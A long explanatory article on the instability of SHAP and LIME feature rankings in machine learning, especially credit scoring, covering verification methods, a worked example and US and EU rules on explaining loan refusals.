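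A single unstable pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable, however unimportant the pair's features are, and larger tables have more pairs. The paper's introduction says that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of datasets, but the survey did not measure that. The paper also calls the figure conservative, because a test with 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the test can also wrongly count a pair as unstable. A pair with a true rate of 8 percent, which is below the threshold, has a 21 percent chance of exceeding it in 20 models. With ten such independent pairs, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one will exceed it.

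### Credit models trained many times

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) shows which ranks change across 100 XGBoost models that differ only in their seed. The models were trained on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. They were about equally good at separating defaulters from other customers. The probability of scoring a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter ranged from 77.4 to 78.1 percent.

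The study ranked 79 features by global importance and used Kendall's W to measure agreement among the rankings. W is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have little in common.

| Features compared | Kendall's W across 100 models |
|---|---|
| All 79 | 0.98 |
| Top five | 0.93 |
| Six whose ranks varied most | 0.34 |

The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. One indicator of repayment status had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The study concludes that moderately important features have unstable ranks. But the six features in the last row were chosen because their ranks varied, so that row's value of 0.34 is not typical of features in the middle of the list.

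In the same dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that two monthly bill amounts still swapped ranks 16 percent of the time after averaging across 25 models. A dataset can therefore count as unstable in their survey even if its top feature hardly ever changes.

These rankings are global, but an applicant receives an individual one. Caraker and colleagues argue that individual rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over people reduces noise. But they assume that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged. For the applicant with unusually low income, one feature ranked clearly first under the first model and also ranked first under the second, even though the two models' global rankings were opposite.

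They also tested individual rankings on 10,000 simulated loan applications with five correlated types of income. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 percent got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. The chance that retraining once would change the reason is lower, because the 43 percent includes applicants for whom only one of the 25 models gave a different reason. For those applicants, two models picked at random would disagree only 8 percent of the time.

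Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, compared ordinary models with cost-sensitive ones on four real credit datasets. Cost-sensitive models learn to reduce the money lost through wrong decisions, so mistakes on large loans can count for more. For each dataset, they retrained the models on 25 samples at each of several default rates and used SHAP and LIME to explain individual predictions for the same 300 applicants.

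The cost-sensitive models had less stable attributions on all four datasets, and generally less stable rankings. Instability usually increased when defaults were rare, especially when they made up 1 or 3 percent of the training data. However, the training rows and the explainers changed along with the models, so the study does not show how much of the instability came from the models. The two kinds of model also differed in accuracy. For boosted trees, the ordinary version had an 84 percent probability of ranking a defaulter above a non-defaulter, compared with 80 percent for the cost-sensitive version.

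### Should the ranking change when the model does?

One reply is that a changed ranking is correct if the model has changed, because the old ranking would misdescribe the new model. *First-Mover Bias* notes that SHAP's formal guarantees apply only to a fixed model.

There is good evidence that the models differ. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on the breast cancer data, with new background rows each time, and found that 11 percent of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87 percent across 20 separately trained networks. Part of this difference may come from using different people for training and testing. In a similar experiment with XGBoost, using the same people each time reduced unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435, so most of the instability remained.

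*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compared six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will travel by air. The models' accuracies were within four percentage points, but the average Jaccard similarity of their top five features was only 0.44. Retraining the same model also changed its top five, with a similarity of 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.38 for one of the neural networks.

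Balfaqih and Arief checked the explanations by replacing each model's top five features with average values. This changed the predicted probabilities by about 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for random features. They conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models. The test shows that each top five contains influential features, but not that they are in the right order. A stronger test would also replace one model's top five features in another model and check whether the predictions change less.

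Exact computation is less helpful to someone who wants to learn about the world rather than about one trained model, such as a doctor who asks whether a tumour's perimeter or area is the better sign of cancer. In the breast cancer data, models trained with two different seeds ranked these features in opposite orders about 48 percent of the time. Each ranking could be correct for its own model, so the doctor should not report either one as a finding about tumours.

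The reply becomes useful, though, if the doctor compares several models. When each ranking correctly describes an accurate model, disagreement between the rankings suggests that no single feature is clearly the best predictor in the data. Perimeter and area both measure size, so the doctor can conclude that size helps to predict cancer without choosing between the two. Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a feature helps prediction, but it does not show that the feature causes the outcome. All the models were trained on the same data and may share its biases.

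More data can help to settle the order. For a linear model with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ rows, the variance of the estimated difference between two coefficients is at least

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

At a correlation of 0.98, a study needs 50 times as many rows to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features. If the true coefficients are equal, the features have no true order. An experiment that varies one feature while holding the other fixed avoids the correlation problem. A bank could vary loan size and duration separately, but a doctor cannot do the same with the perimeter and area of a patient's tumour.

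## Which remedies make a ranking reliable?

More sampling can make a ranking more accurate, and statistical tests can show which features differ by more than the random error. The tests usually verify only the first few positions, so a reliable report often names one or two leading features and leaves the others tied. These remedies don't determine which model or background dataset to use.

### Fixing the seed

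Fixing the random seed makes every run repeat the same sampling error. If 16 percent of seeds wrongly rank savings above loan size, the bank has a 16 percent chance of picking one of them. An auditor who reruns the calculation with that seed will get the same wrong order and may take it as confirmation.

An analyst who can choose the seed can try several and report the ranking they prefer. Among ten seeds, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one ranks savings first. A fixed seed is still useful for debugging and for reproducing a published figure, but the analyst should choose it before seeing any results.

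### Testing the order

Goldwasser and Hooker test the ranking itself, one position at a time.

1. Estimate every attribution and its standard error. For KernelSHAP, they refit the regression to 250 random resamples of the coalitions already evaluated, which requires no further runs of the model.
2. Take the feature with the largest estimate. The null hypothesis is that at least one lower-ranked feature has an exact attribution as large or larger.
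3. Test the leader against every lower-ranked feature. If it passes every comparison, its first place is verified.
4. Test the second feature against all those below it, then the third, and stop at the first failure.

For two features with independent errors, the test starts from the lead in standard errors:

$$z_{1j}=\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_j^2}}$$

Here $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the estimated attributions, and $s_1$ and $s_j$ are their standard errors. The p-value against the runner-up is $2[1-\Phi(z_{12})]$. It includes a factor of 2 because the analyst tests whichever feature happened to come first. At an error rate of 5 percent, the lead must therefore be at least 1.96 standard errors.

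An earlier version of the paper compared each feature only with the next one down, which can fail badly when some attributions are noisier than others. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) shows this with five normally distributed quantities. Four have small variances, and the fifth has the highest mean but a very large variance. If the fifth happens to rank below the runner-up, the winner can beat the runner-up with a p-value of 0.000000002 and still not be the true leader. In this setting, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent is wrong at least 34.4 percent of the time. Comparing the winner with the noisy quantity as well gives a p-value of 0.42, so the corrected test does not verify the winner as the true leader.

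*Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) offers a simpler rule. The analyst divides the top feature's lead over each other feature by that lead's standard error and checks that the smallest ratio exceeds 1.96. For independent estimates, this gives the same result as the corrected test. The rule is also valid for correlated estimates if the standard errors account for the correlation.

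The same tests can verify a set of top features without putting them in order. To verify a top three, the analyst tests each of its members against every feature outside it.

The probability of verifying any wrong position is at most $\alpha$, the error rate the analyst chose. This guarantee applies to each explanation separately, so a bank that explains 10,000 decisions with $\alpha = 0.1$ could issue up to 1,000 explanations with an error in the verified part. It also covers only the error from random draws that vary during the calculation. If the program reuses one random sample of background rows for every coalition, the standard errors do not include the error from that sample.

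### Sampling until the order is clear

If an analyst keeps sampling until an ordinary test confirms both of the top two ranks, the error rate rises, because each new test is another chance to mistake noise for a clear lead. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms for this problem.

StableSHAP estimates each feature's attribution separately by adding features in random orders. It starts with 100 samples per feature and runs the tests. If a pair fails, it estimates how many samples that pair would need to pass, recomputes both attributions with that many, and tests again. For instance, a lead of 0.8 standard errors needs about four times as many samples to reach the 1.64 required at $\alpha = 0.1$. The algorithm stops when it has verified the requested positions or when a feature reaches 10,000 samples.

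This directs computation to the features whose order is in doubt. In one explanation of a census income prediction, occupation and weekly working hours ranked eighth and eleventh but still needed extra samples because their estimates were unusually noisy.

SPRT-SHAP works with KernelSHAP, which estimates all the attributions at once. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945 for data that arrive gradually. After every 1,000 samples, it divides the likelihood of the estimates if the observed lead is real by their likelihood if the two features tie. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this ratio must reach 8. When the runner-up is the closest rival, that requires a lead of about 2.35 standard errors, which takes about twice as many samples as a lead of 1.64.

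Wald's guarantee assumes that the analyst fixes the size of the lead under test in advance, but SPRT-SHAP uses the observed lead. With unlimited sampling, the estimates for two tied features would eventually differ by 2.35 standard errors by chance. The algorithm's limit of 50,000 samples therefore helps to control errors as well as computation.

For LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker adapt S-LIME, which keeps sampling until the choice of the next feature is clear. To verify $K$ features, they run each of its tests at an error rate of $\alpha/(2K)$, or 1 percent for five features and $\alpha = 0.1$. They add three lines of code that flag when S-LIME reaches its limit of 100,000 samples without passing every test. Their version assumes the runner-up is always the closest rival and, like S-LIME, does not test the order of the final coefficients.

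### What the experiments found

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on neural networks trained on five datasets, explaining 30 predictions from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. The error rates stayed below $\alpha$ throughout. On the census data, they also ran ordinary permutation sampling with the same total number of samples as StableSHAP, spread equally over the features, and its error rate often exceeded $\alpha$.

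These results cover only predictions for which the algorithm finished in at least 90 percent of attempts, so they don't show how it performs on close rankings. The experiments used the most common ranking among the repeats as the correct answer. For the census data, which have 12 features, exact Shapley values would have been a stronger check and required only 4,096 coalitions.

Longer lists are harder to verify. In the earlier version of the paper, SPRT-SHAP could not reliably verify the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets, while RankSHAP, the predecessor of StableSHAP, verified it on all five with error rates of 2 percent or less. Both methods needed about 2,000 samples to verify the top two features on three datasets, which is close to the number KernelSHAP uses by default.

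Ranking features with close importance scores can take many more model evaluations. StableSHAP's first round on the census data takes 24,000, because each of the 1,200 samples compares two coalitions and each coalition uses ten background rows. If every feature reached its limit, the total would be 2.4 million.

### When two features tie

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two features. Suppose loan size's lead over savings varies by 20 points from one sample to the next.

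| True lead | Samples needed for a lead of 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 384 |
| 1 point | 1,537 |
| 0.1 points | 153,664 |
| 0 (exact tie) | No number is enough |

When two features are exactly tied, extra samples shrink the observed gap and its standard error together, so StableSHAP usually reaches its limit and correctly returns "Failed to verify". Sometimes, though, chance produces a large enough gap for the algorithm to verify an order that does not exist. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated true means tied at the cut-off, with 10,000 draws for each setting. The error rates were often close to the permitted 5 percent and almost never above it.

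A test that finds no significant difference between two features does not prove they are tied, because the analyst may have used too few samples. To show that they are practically equal, the analyst can choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and check that the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within it. With that margin, an interval from −0.3 to 0.7 points would pass, while one from −4 to 5 would leave the order unknown.

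An earlier method, SHAP@k, builds such a margin into its search by accepting a feature if it is within $\varepsilon$ of the true top group. Goldwasser and Hooker count this as a weakness because the reported set may contain a wrong feature. But when features are nearly tied, the margin allows the search to finish, and the error is never larger than the $\varepsilon$ the analyst has agreed to ignore.

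### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Instead of testing the order, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put an interval around each attribution. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the surrogate's errors as random noise:

$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

Here $z$ records which features are present in the artificial applicant or coalition, $f(z)$ is the model's output, $\phi$ contains the attributions, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the sample. Bayesian regression produces a probability distribution for each attribution. The middle 95 percent of this distribution is the credible interval.

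Each interval is centred on the attribution that the ordinary method would give for the same samples, so the ranking stays the same. The interval shows how far each attribution might move with unlimited sampling at the same settings. It does not cover a change of kernel width or background dataset. An interval can also be very narrow when the surrogate fits the model poorly, so a separate measure describes that fit.

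Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by calculating them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the estimate from 10,000 samples. The target was 95 percent.

| Dataset | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest within two years) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |

On these two tables, BayesSHAP's intervals missed at least twice as often as they should. This may be because the surrogate's errors come from interactions in the model and are not random. If KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition, no sampling error remains, but the formula still gives an interval of nonzero width whenever the model has interactions.

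The methods can also estimate how many more samples are needed to reach an interval of a given width. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a single default number of samples is too small for some predictions and larger than necessary for others.

Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were 53 percent more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. They measured stability under small changes to the input, so the figure does not measure a reduction in the noise floor. The tests also used a new sampling method that concentrates on the most uncertain samples, which may account for the gain. They acknowledge that their methods share LIME's difficulty with strongly non-linear models. The methods are also probably open to the same manipulation, in which a model is built to behave differently on artificial inputs to hide how it treats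 real people.

### Why separate intervals don't settle the order

Slack and colleagues read overlapping intervals as a sign that the most important feature is unclear. That is a reasonable first check, but the order depends on the error in the difference between two attributions:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2)=s_1^2+s_2^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_1,\hat\phi_2)$$

Suppose loan size leads savings by 3 points and each attribution has a standard error of 1 point. Their 95 percent intervals overlap, because each extends 1.96 points either side. Whether the lead is clear depends on the correlation between the two errors.

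| Correlation of the errors | Standard error of the difference | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.90 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| +0.8 | 0.63 | 4.7 |

The two intervals look the same in every row, but the lead passes the 1.96 threshold only in the last two rows. SHAP attributions sum to a fixed total, which tends to make the correlation between the two attributions negative. A shared background sample can make the correlation positive if the sample raises or lowers both attributions together.

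The chance of error also grows with the number of features. If 16 features have independent 95 percent intervals, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one interval misses its feature's exact value. Tukey's test, a standard method for comparing many averages, therefore requires a lead of about 3.4 standard errors for 16 independent features with equal errors. Sood proves that 1.96 is enough when the analyst only wants to verify the observed leader or the observed top group, and reaching that threshold takes about a third as many samples.

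### What each remedy leaves untouched

| Remedy | What it improves | What can still change or distort the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Repeatability | Sampling error, which stays hidden |
| More or better-chosen coalitions | KernelSHAP's coalition noise | A small random background sample |
| S-LIME | The choice of features | Kernel width, bins and close final coefficients |
| DLIME | Repeatability | The training sample and the choice of clusters |
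| StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP | Confidence in the verified positions | Exact ties and the choice of background |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Knowledge of the sampling error | The error itself, and a poor surrogate |
| Interventional SHAP for trees | Dependence on split order | The choice of background rows |
| Averaging over retrained models | Dependence on the training seed | Feature representation; the average may not describe the deployed model |

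### A worked example with five runs

An analyst who uses a standard package can apply the same reasoning to a few reruns. Suppose a model has four features, and the analyst runs KernelSHAP five times on one applicant, drawing 100 new background rows each time. The program evaluates every coalition, so the background is the only source of variation. The attributions are in percentage points.

| Run | Loan size | Savings | Credit history | Duration |
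|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Average | 12.0 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The averages are the attributions to report. They equal the result of a single run with all 500 background rows, so they are more accurate than those from any one of the five runs.

Next, the analyst subtracts the savings attribution from the loan size attribution within each run. The differences are 2.8, 2.2, 3.4, 2.5 and 3.1, with an average of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 0.21. Treating the two features as independent would have given 0.69, because it ignores that their attributions rose and fell together.

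| Difference | Average | Standard error | Average ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size − savings | 2.8 | 0.21 | 13.2 |
| Loan size − credit history | 3.2 | 0.48 | 6.7 |
| Loan size − duration | 3.5 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| Savings − credit history | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Savings − duration | 0.7 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Credit history − duration | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.5 |

Sood's threshold of 1.96 assumes known standard errors. Here they are estimated from only five runs, so the t-distribution gives a stricter threshold of 2.78. Loan size is the clear leader because its smallest ratio is 6.7. That ratio is for its lead over credit history, even though savings is the runner-up. The ratio for savings over credit history is below the threshold, so the analyst stops and reports the three features other than loan size as tied.

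"Tied" here means that five runs did not separate the features. The 95 percent interval for savings minus duration is −0.6 to 2.0 points, so savings may have a real lead over duration. If savings' 0.4-point lead over credit history is real, confirming it would take about 50 runs. The analyst should set the new number of runs in advance and not stop as soon as the result looks clear.

Five runs can also give a misleading estimate of the spread. Conti and colleagues found that five runs made the features in the mobile phone data look more distinct than they were, although the number of runs usually made little difference to their measure of separation. With 20 runs, the threshold falls to 2.09 and the estimated spread is more reliable.

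In a longer table, a group of features can stand apart from the rest even if its members have no clear order. For LIME explanations on the Churn dataset, Conti and colleagues found that the top six features were separate from the others in about 60 percent of cases, and the top four in about 30 percent. A cut-off at four probably often split a group of similarly important features. A "top two" would also split such a group in the example above, so the analyst should list either loan size alone or all four features.

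### Reporting the ranking

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and its output, the definition of the features, the background, the value function, the sampling design, the budget, the seeds and the remaining uncertainty. It also covers the method's mathematical guarantees, checks of the explanation and known ways it can fail. Studies should also record the package version.

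For a single ranking, the analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the background population, settings, number of runs, seeds and error rate before looking at any attributions.
2. Redraw everything that is meant to be random in each run, including the background rows if they are a sample.
3. Average the attributions, test the paired differences from the top down, and group the features that the runs do not separate.
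4. Repeat the explanation once with a much larger budget. If a verified position changes, investigate before publishing the ranking.
5. Publish the result with the settings.

The record for the worked example could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Frozen credit model; probability of default |
| Features | Four separate columns, ranked by absolute attribution |
| Explainer | KernelSHAP, shap 0.52.0 |
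| Value function | Interventional |
| Background | 100 rows per run, drawn from all training applicants |
| Budget | All 16 coalitions, five runs |
| Seeds | 1 to 5, chosen in advance |
| Test | Paired differences, 5 percent error rate |
| First | Loan size, +12.0 points |
| Tied for second | Savings, +9.2; credit history, +8.8; duration, +8.5 |

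## Can an unstable ranking justify a decision about a person?

An unstable ranking can help justify a decision if the reasons the bank takes from it stay the same on every run. The decision itself usually doesn't depend on the ranking, because the model predicts a risk and the bank compares it with a cut-off before the explainer runs. Instability mainly affects the reasons the bank gives the applicant for refusing her.

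### What a developer, a validator and a lender need

A developer looking for errors can use the ranking as a list of things to check. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Once an explanation points to the snow, the developer can test the model on pictures of dogs with snow added. A misleading ranking wastes some time, and rerunning the explainer makes it less likely that a real fault goes unnoticed. If a faulty feature reaches the top five in 70 percent of runs, three independent runs will all miss it less than 3 percent of the time.

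A validator, who checks the finished model before the bank relies on it, needs a ranking that describes the model and not just one run of the explainer, because the ranking may help decide whether the bank can use the model at all. But the validator can average over many runs and has other evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification. It also proposes training models so that different explainers agree about them. A validator should give such agreement less weight, because the model was trained to produce it and two explainers can agree on a wrong answer.

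A lender has to explain one decision to one person, so errors can't average out across applicants. Bauer and colleagues note that an explanation can help the applicant decide whether to take legal action or how to improve their score. It can also help bank staff decide whether to overrule the model, so an unstable ranking can change the decision. A loan officer might overrule a refusal if the ranking puts first a debt that the applicant has just repaid, but let the refusal stand if another run ranks a different feature first.

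### One refusal, two notices

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30 percent and gives three reasons for each refusal. An applicant's predicted risk is 42 percent, and the baseline is 20 percent. The bank runs KernelSHAP twice on its 16-feature table, with the same background rows but different randomly sampled coalitions.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size | +9.0 | +9.2 |
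| Savings | +7.0 | +6.9 |
| Loan duration | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| Existing credit lines | +3.9 | +4.1 |
| Other 12 features together | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | +22.0 | +22.0 |

The refusal is the same in both cases, but the third reason is loan duration in the first notice and existing credit lines in the second. The applicant might ask for a different repayment period after reading the first notice, or pay off another loan after reading the second.

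If the exact attributions of these two features differ by 0.2 points, and the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, two runs will give different third reasons about 43 percent of the time. If none of the other 12 features adds more than 1.5 points, a notice with four reasons would list the same features on almost every run. The bank can avoid the problem by ending the list at a large gap between attributions. It should also leave out any feature that lowered her risk, however high it ranks.

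She can't learn from either notice what would get the loan approved, because the attributions compare her application with the background rows. To find out, the bank can run the model on a changed application, such as one for a smaller loan. If the model is frozen, the result doesn't depend on a seed.

### How practitioners handle conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four said attributions from different methods are not directly comparable, so they compare rankings and signs instead.

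Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions. The network used seven features to predict whether a defendant had a high COMPAS score, which courts use as a measure of the risk of reoffending. The explanations came from six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. In 68 percent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure does not measure how often methods disagree in practice.

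Participants then said which explanation they would rely on. KernelSHAP was the most popular, and they gave three main kinds of reason.

| Reason for preferring an explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has better theory or is more recent | 33% |
| The explanation matches intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% |

A match with intuition is weak support, since one purpose of an explanation is to reveal behaviour that nobody expected.

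Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measures such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, represents only 12 of these 14 people.

The study compared different methods, not reruns of one method. KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions, so resampling them could not have changed its results. But someone who chooses between two methods by intuition could also choose between two random seeds by intuition.

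### Reasons for refusal in US law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses consumer credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the statement of reasons must give the "principal reason(s)", and the lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, has more detail.

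- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

Neither text names SHAP, LIME or any stability standard, and neither requires the lender to rank the reasons. The CFPB's sample notice is a checklist, so swapping the top two features in a ranking would not change it.

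The commentary does not require any one method for selecting reasons, but it gives two examples for credit scores. One finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The other uses the average for all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

For a scorecard that only adds up points for each feature, these shortfalls are SHAP attributions with the sign reversed, and the two comparison groups are two background datasets. Suppose the applicant gets 10 points for savings and 12 for loan size.

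| Comparison group | Average points for savings | Average points for loan size | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25 | 24 | Savings (15) |
| Applicants who only just passed | 18 | 22 | Loan size (10) |

Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, so lenders have some choice of estimand. But neither example involves random draws, and the commentary has no standard for how much a result may vary between runs. It is also unclear how to apply "substantially similar" to a model with interactions, because the points for one feature depend on the others.

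The 2026 amendments to Regulation B left the commentary on reasons for refusal unchanged. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the amendments took effect on 21 July and cover disparate impact (neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group), statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes.

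Earlier guidance addressed explainers more directly. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate the explanations' accuracy. The CFPB withdrew the circular and dozens of other documents in May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The withdrawal did not change the regulation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

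### The right to explanation in the EU

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. An organisation must have based the decision on the system's output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

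The July 2026 amendment to the Act made it less clear when this right applies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to delays in technical standards and national oversight. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, most of the Act still became applicable on 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have kept the August 2026 date. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect on credit scoring until December 2027.

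Other EU rules cover credit decisions. Bauer and colleagues cite the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which requires member states to let consumers request a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks. They also discuss a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under the General Data Protection Regulation. An Austrian consumer could not get a mobile phone contract because of a poor score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the score, and that trade secrecy was not an absolute defence.

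Bauer and colleagues think the court meant an explanation of what she would need to change to get a different score. Even a perfectly stable feature ranking does not provide this. None of these EU provisions mentions SHAP, LIME or a stability standard.

### The case against relying on one run

Critics argue that one run cannot count as the explanation when another equally valid run would give different reasons. If only the random seed determines whether loan duration ranks above existing credit lines, the bank has no basis for giving one and leaving out the other. The applicant can't rerun the explainer, and a bank that runs it only once won't notice the problem. Even the top reason may change between runs, as it did in 43 percent of comparisons on one credit dataset.

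A lender who can choose the settings could deliberately try different backgrounds, feature bands or seeds until an awkward reason drops off the notice. For the person in the census data, grouping age into bands moved it from first place to fifth, so a notice with four reasons would no longer have mentioned age. An honest analyst can unintentionally select a ranking in a similar way by rerunning the explainer until the result looks plausible.

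A lender that fixes the settings in advance still chooses them. Bauer and colleagues propose that an independent intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce explainability reports. If the intermediary also chose the settings, the lender could not tune them to get a convenient answer.

### The case for a shortlist

Defenders can reply that random error rarely reorders features whose scores are far apart. In the example above, loan size leads loan duration and existing credit lines by about five points, so it would stay on the list even if those two swapped places on every run. Discarding the whole explanation because the third reason is in doubt would deprive the applicant of two clear ones.

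The lender can also often avoid random draws, because exact SHAP values can be computed against a fixed background for linear models, small tables and many tree ensembles. This answers the objection about seeds but not the one about the choice of background. If the law requires the principal reasons but not their order, a shortlist can be reliable even when the ranking within it is not.

The defence works for the applicant above because the fifth feature adds far fewer points than the fourth. It would fail if seven features each added between 3 and 4 points, since any list of four would then be partly arbitrary. The lender could combine related features, for example by reporting three debt columns as "existing debts". But US law requires specific reasons, so a group as broad as "financial circumstances" might not be acceptable.

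### Correlated features are a separate problem

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino argue that popular explanation methods become unreliable when features are correlated, as they usually are in financial data.

They simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the true order of importance was known. They trained four types of model and compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true order, repeating the experiment 500 times.

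All the methods came close to the true order when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median Spearman correlation for the top ten typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

This is not noise from the random seed, because an accurate model can weight correlated features differently from the process that generated the data. The post does not separate errors in the models from errors in the explanations. For the linear regressions, comparing the explanations with the fitted coefficients would have helped separate them.

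Among the three uses, the criticism is most serious when a validator reads the ranking as evidence of what causes defaults. A US lender, however, has to report the factors that its system actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear. A ranking could therefore be wrong about the causes of default and still give the correct reasons for a refusal.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting explanations for groups of related features, though they acknowledge that these groups can be hard to define. They also recommend testing how the model's output changes when its inputs are varied in structured "what if" scenarios.

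### Choosing a model that needs no explainer

The lender could instead use a model that people can read directly. In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A separate explainer can misdescribe the model, whereas an additive scorecard shows exactly how many points each feature contributed. If the comparison group is fixed, the scorecard gives the same applicant the same reasons every time.

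The models in Krishna and colleagues' own paper show little evidence that simpler models predict less accurately, although the paper raises this common objection.

| Model | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the only one of the four models that is easy to read, tied for first on COMPAS and came within one percentage point of the best model on German Credit. One point is two people in that test set of 200. But both datasets are small, and complex models may have a larger advantage when the lender has more data.

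According to Bauer and colleagues, flexible models can use spending patterns and other digital records, which may help recent immigrants and others without a conventional credit history get loans. A rule that allowed only simple models could therefore keep some of these applicants from getting a loan.

Interpretable models don't remove every source of instability. Retraining can shift weight between correlated features, and the choice of comparison group can change which shortfall is largest. Some interpretable models don't rank features. A single decision tree shows which tests led to a refusal, but their order doesn't show which features matter most. The two loan trees that made identical predictions tested loan size and savings in opposite orders.

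People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting errors. A lender that switches to a scorecard should still check that its staff can recognise a wrong score.
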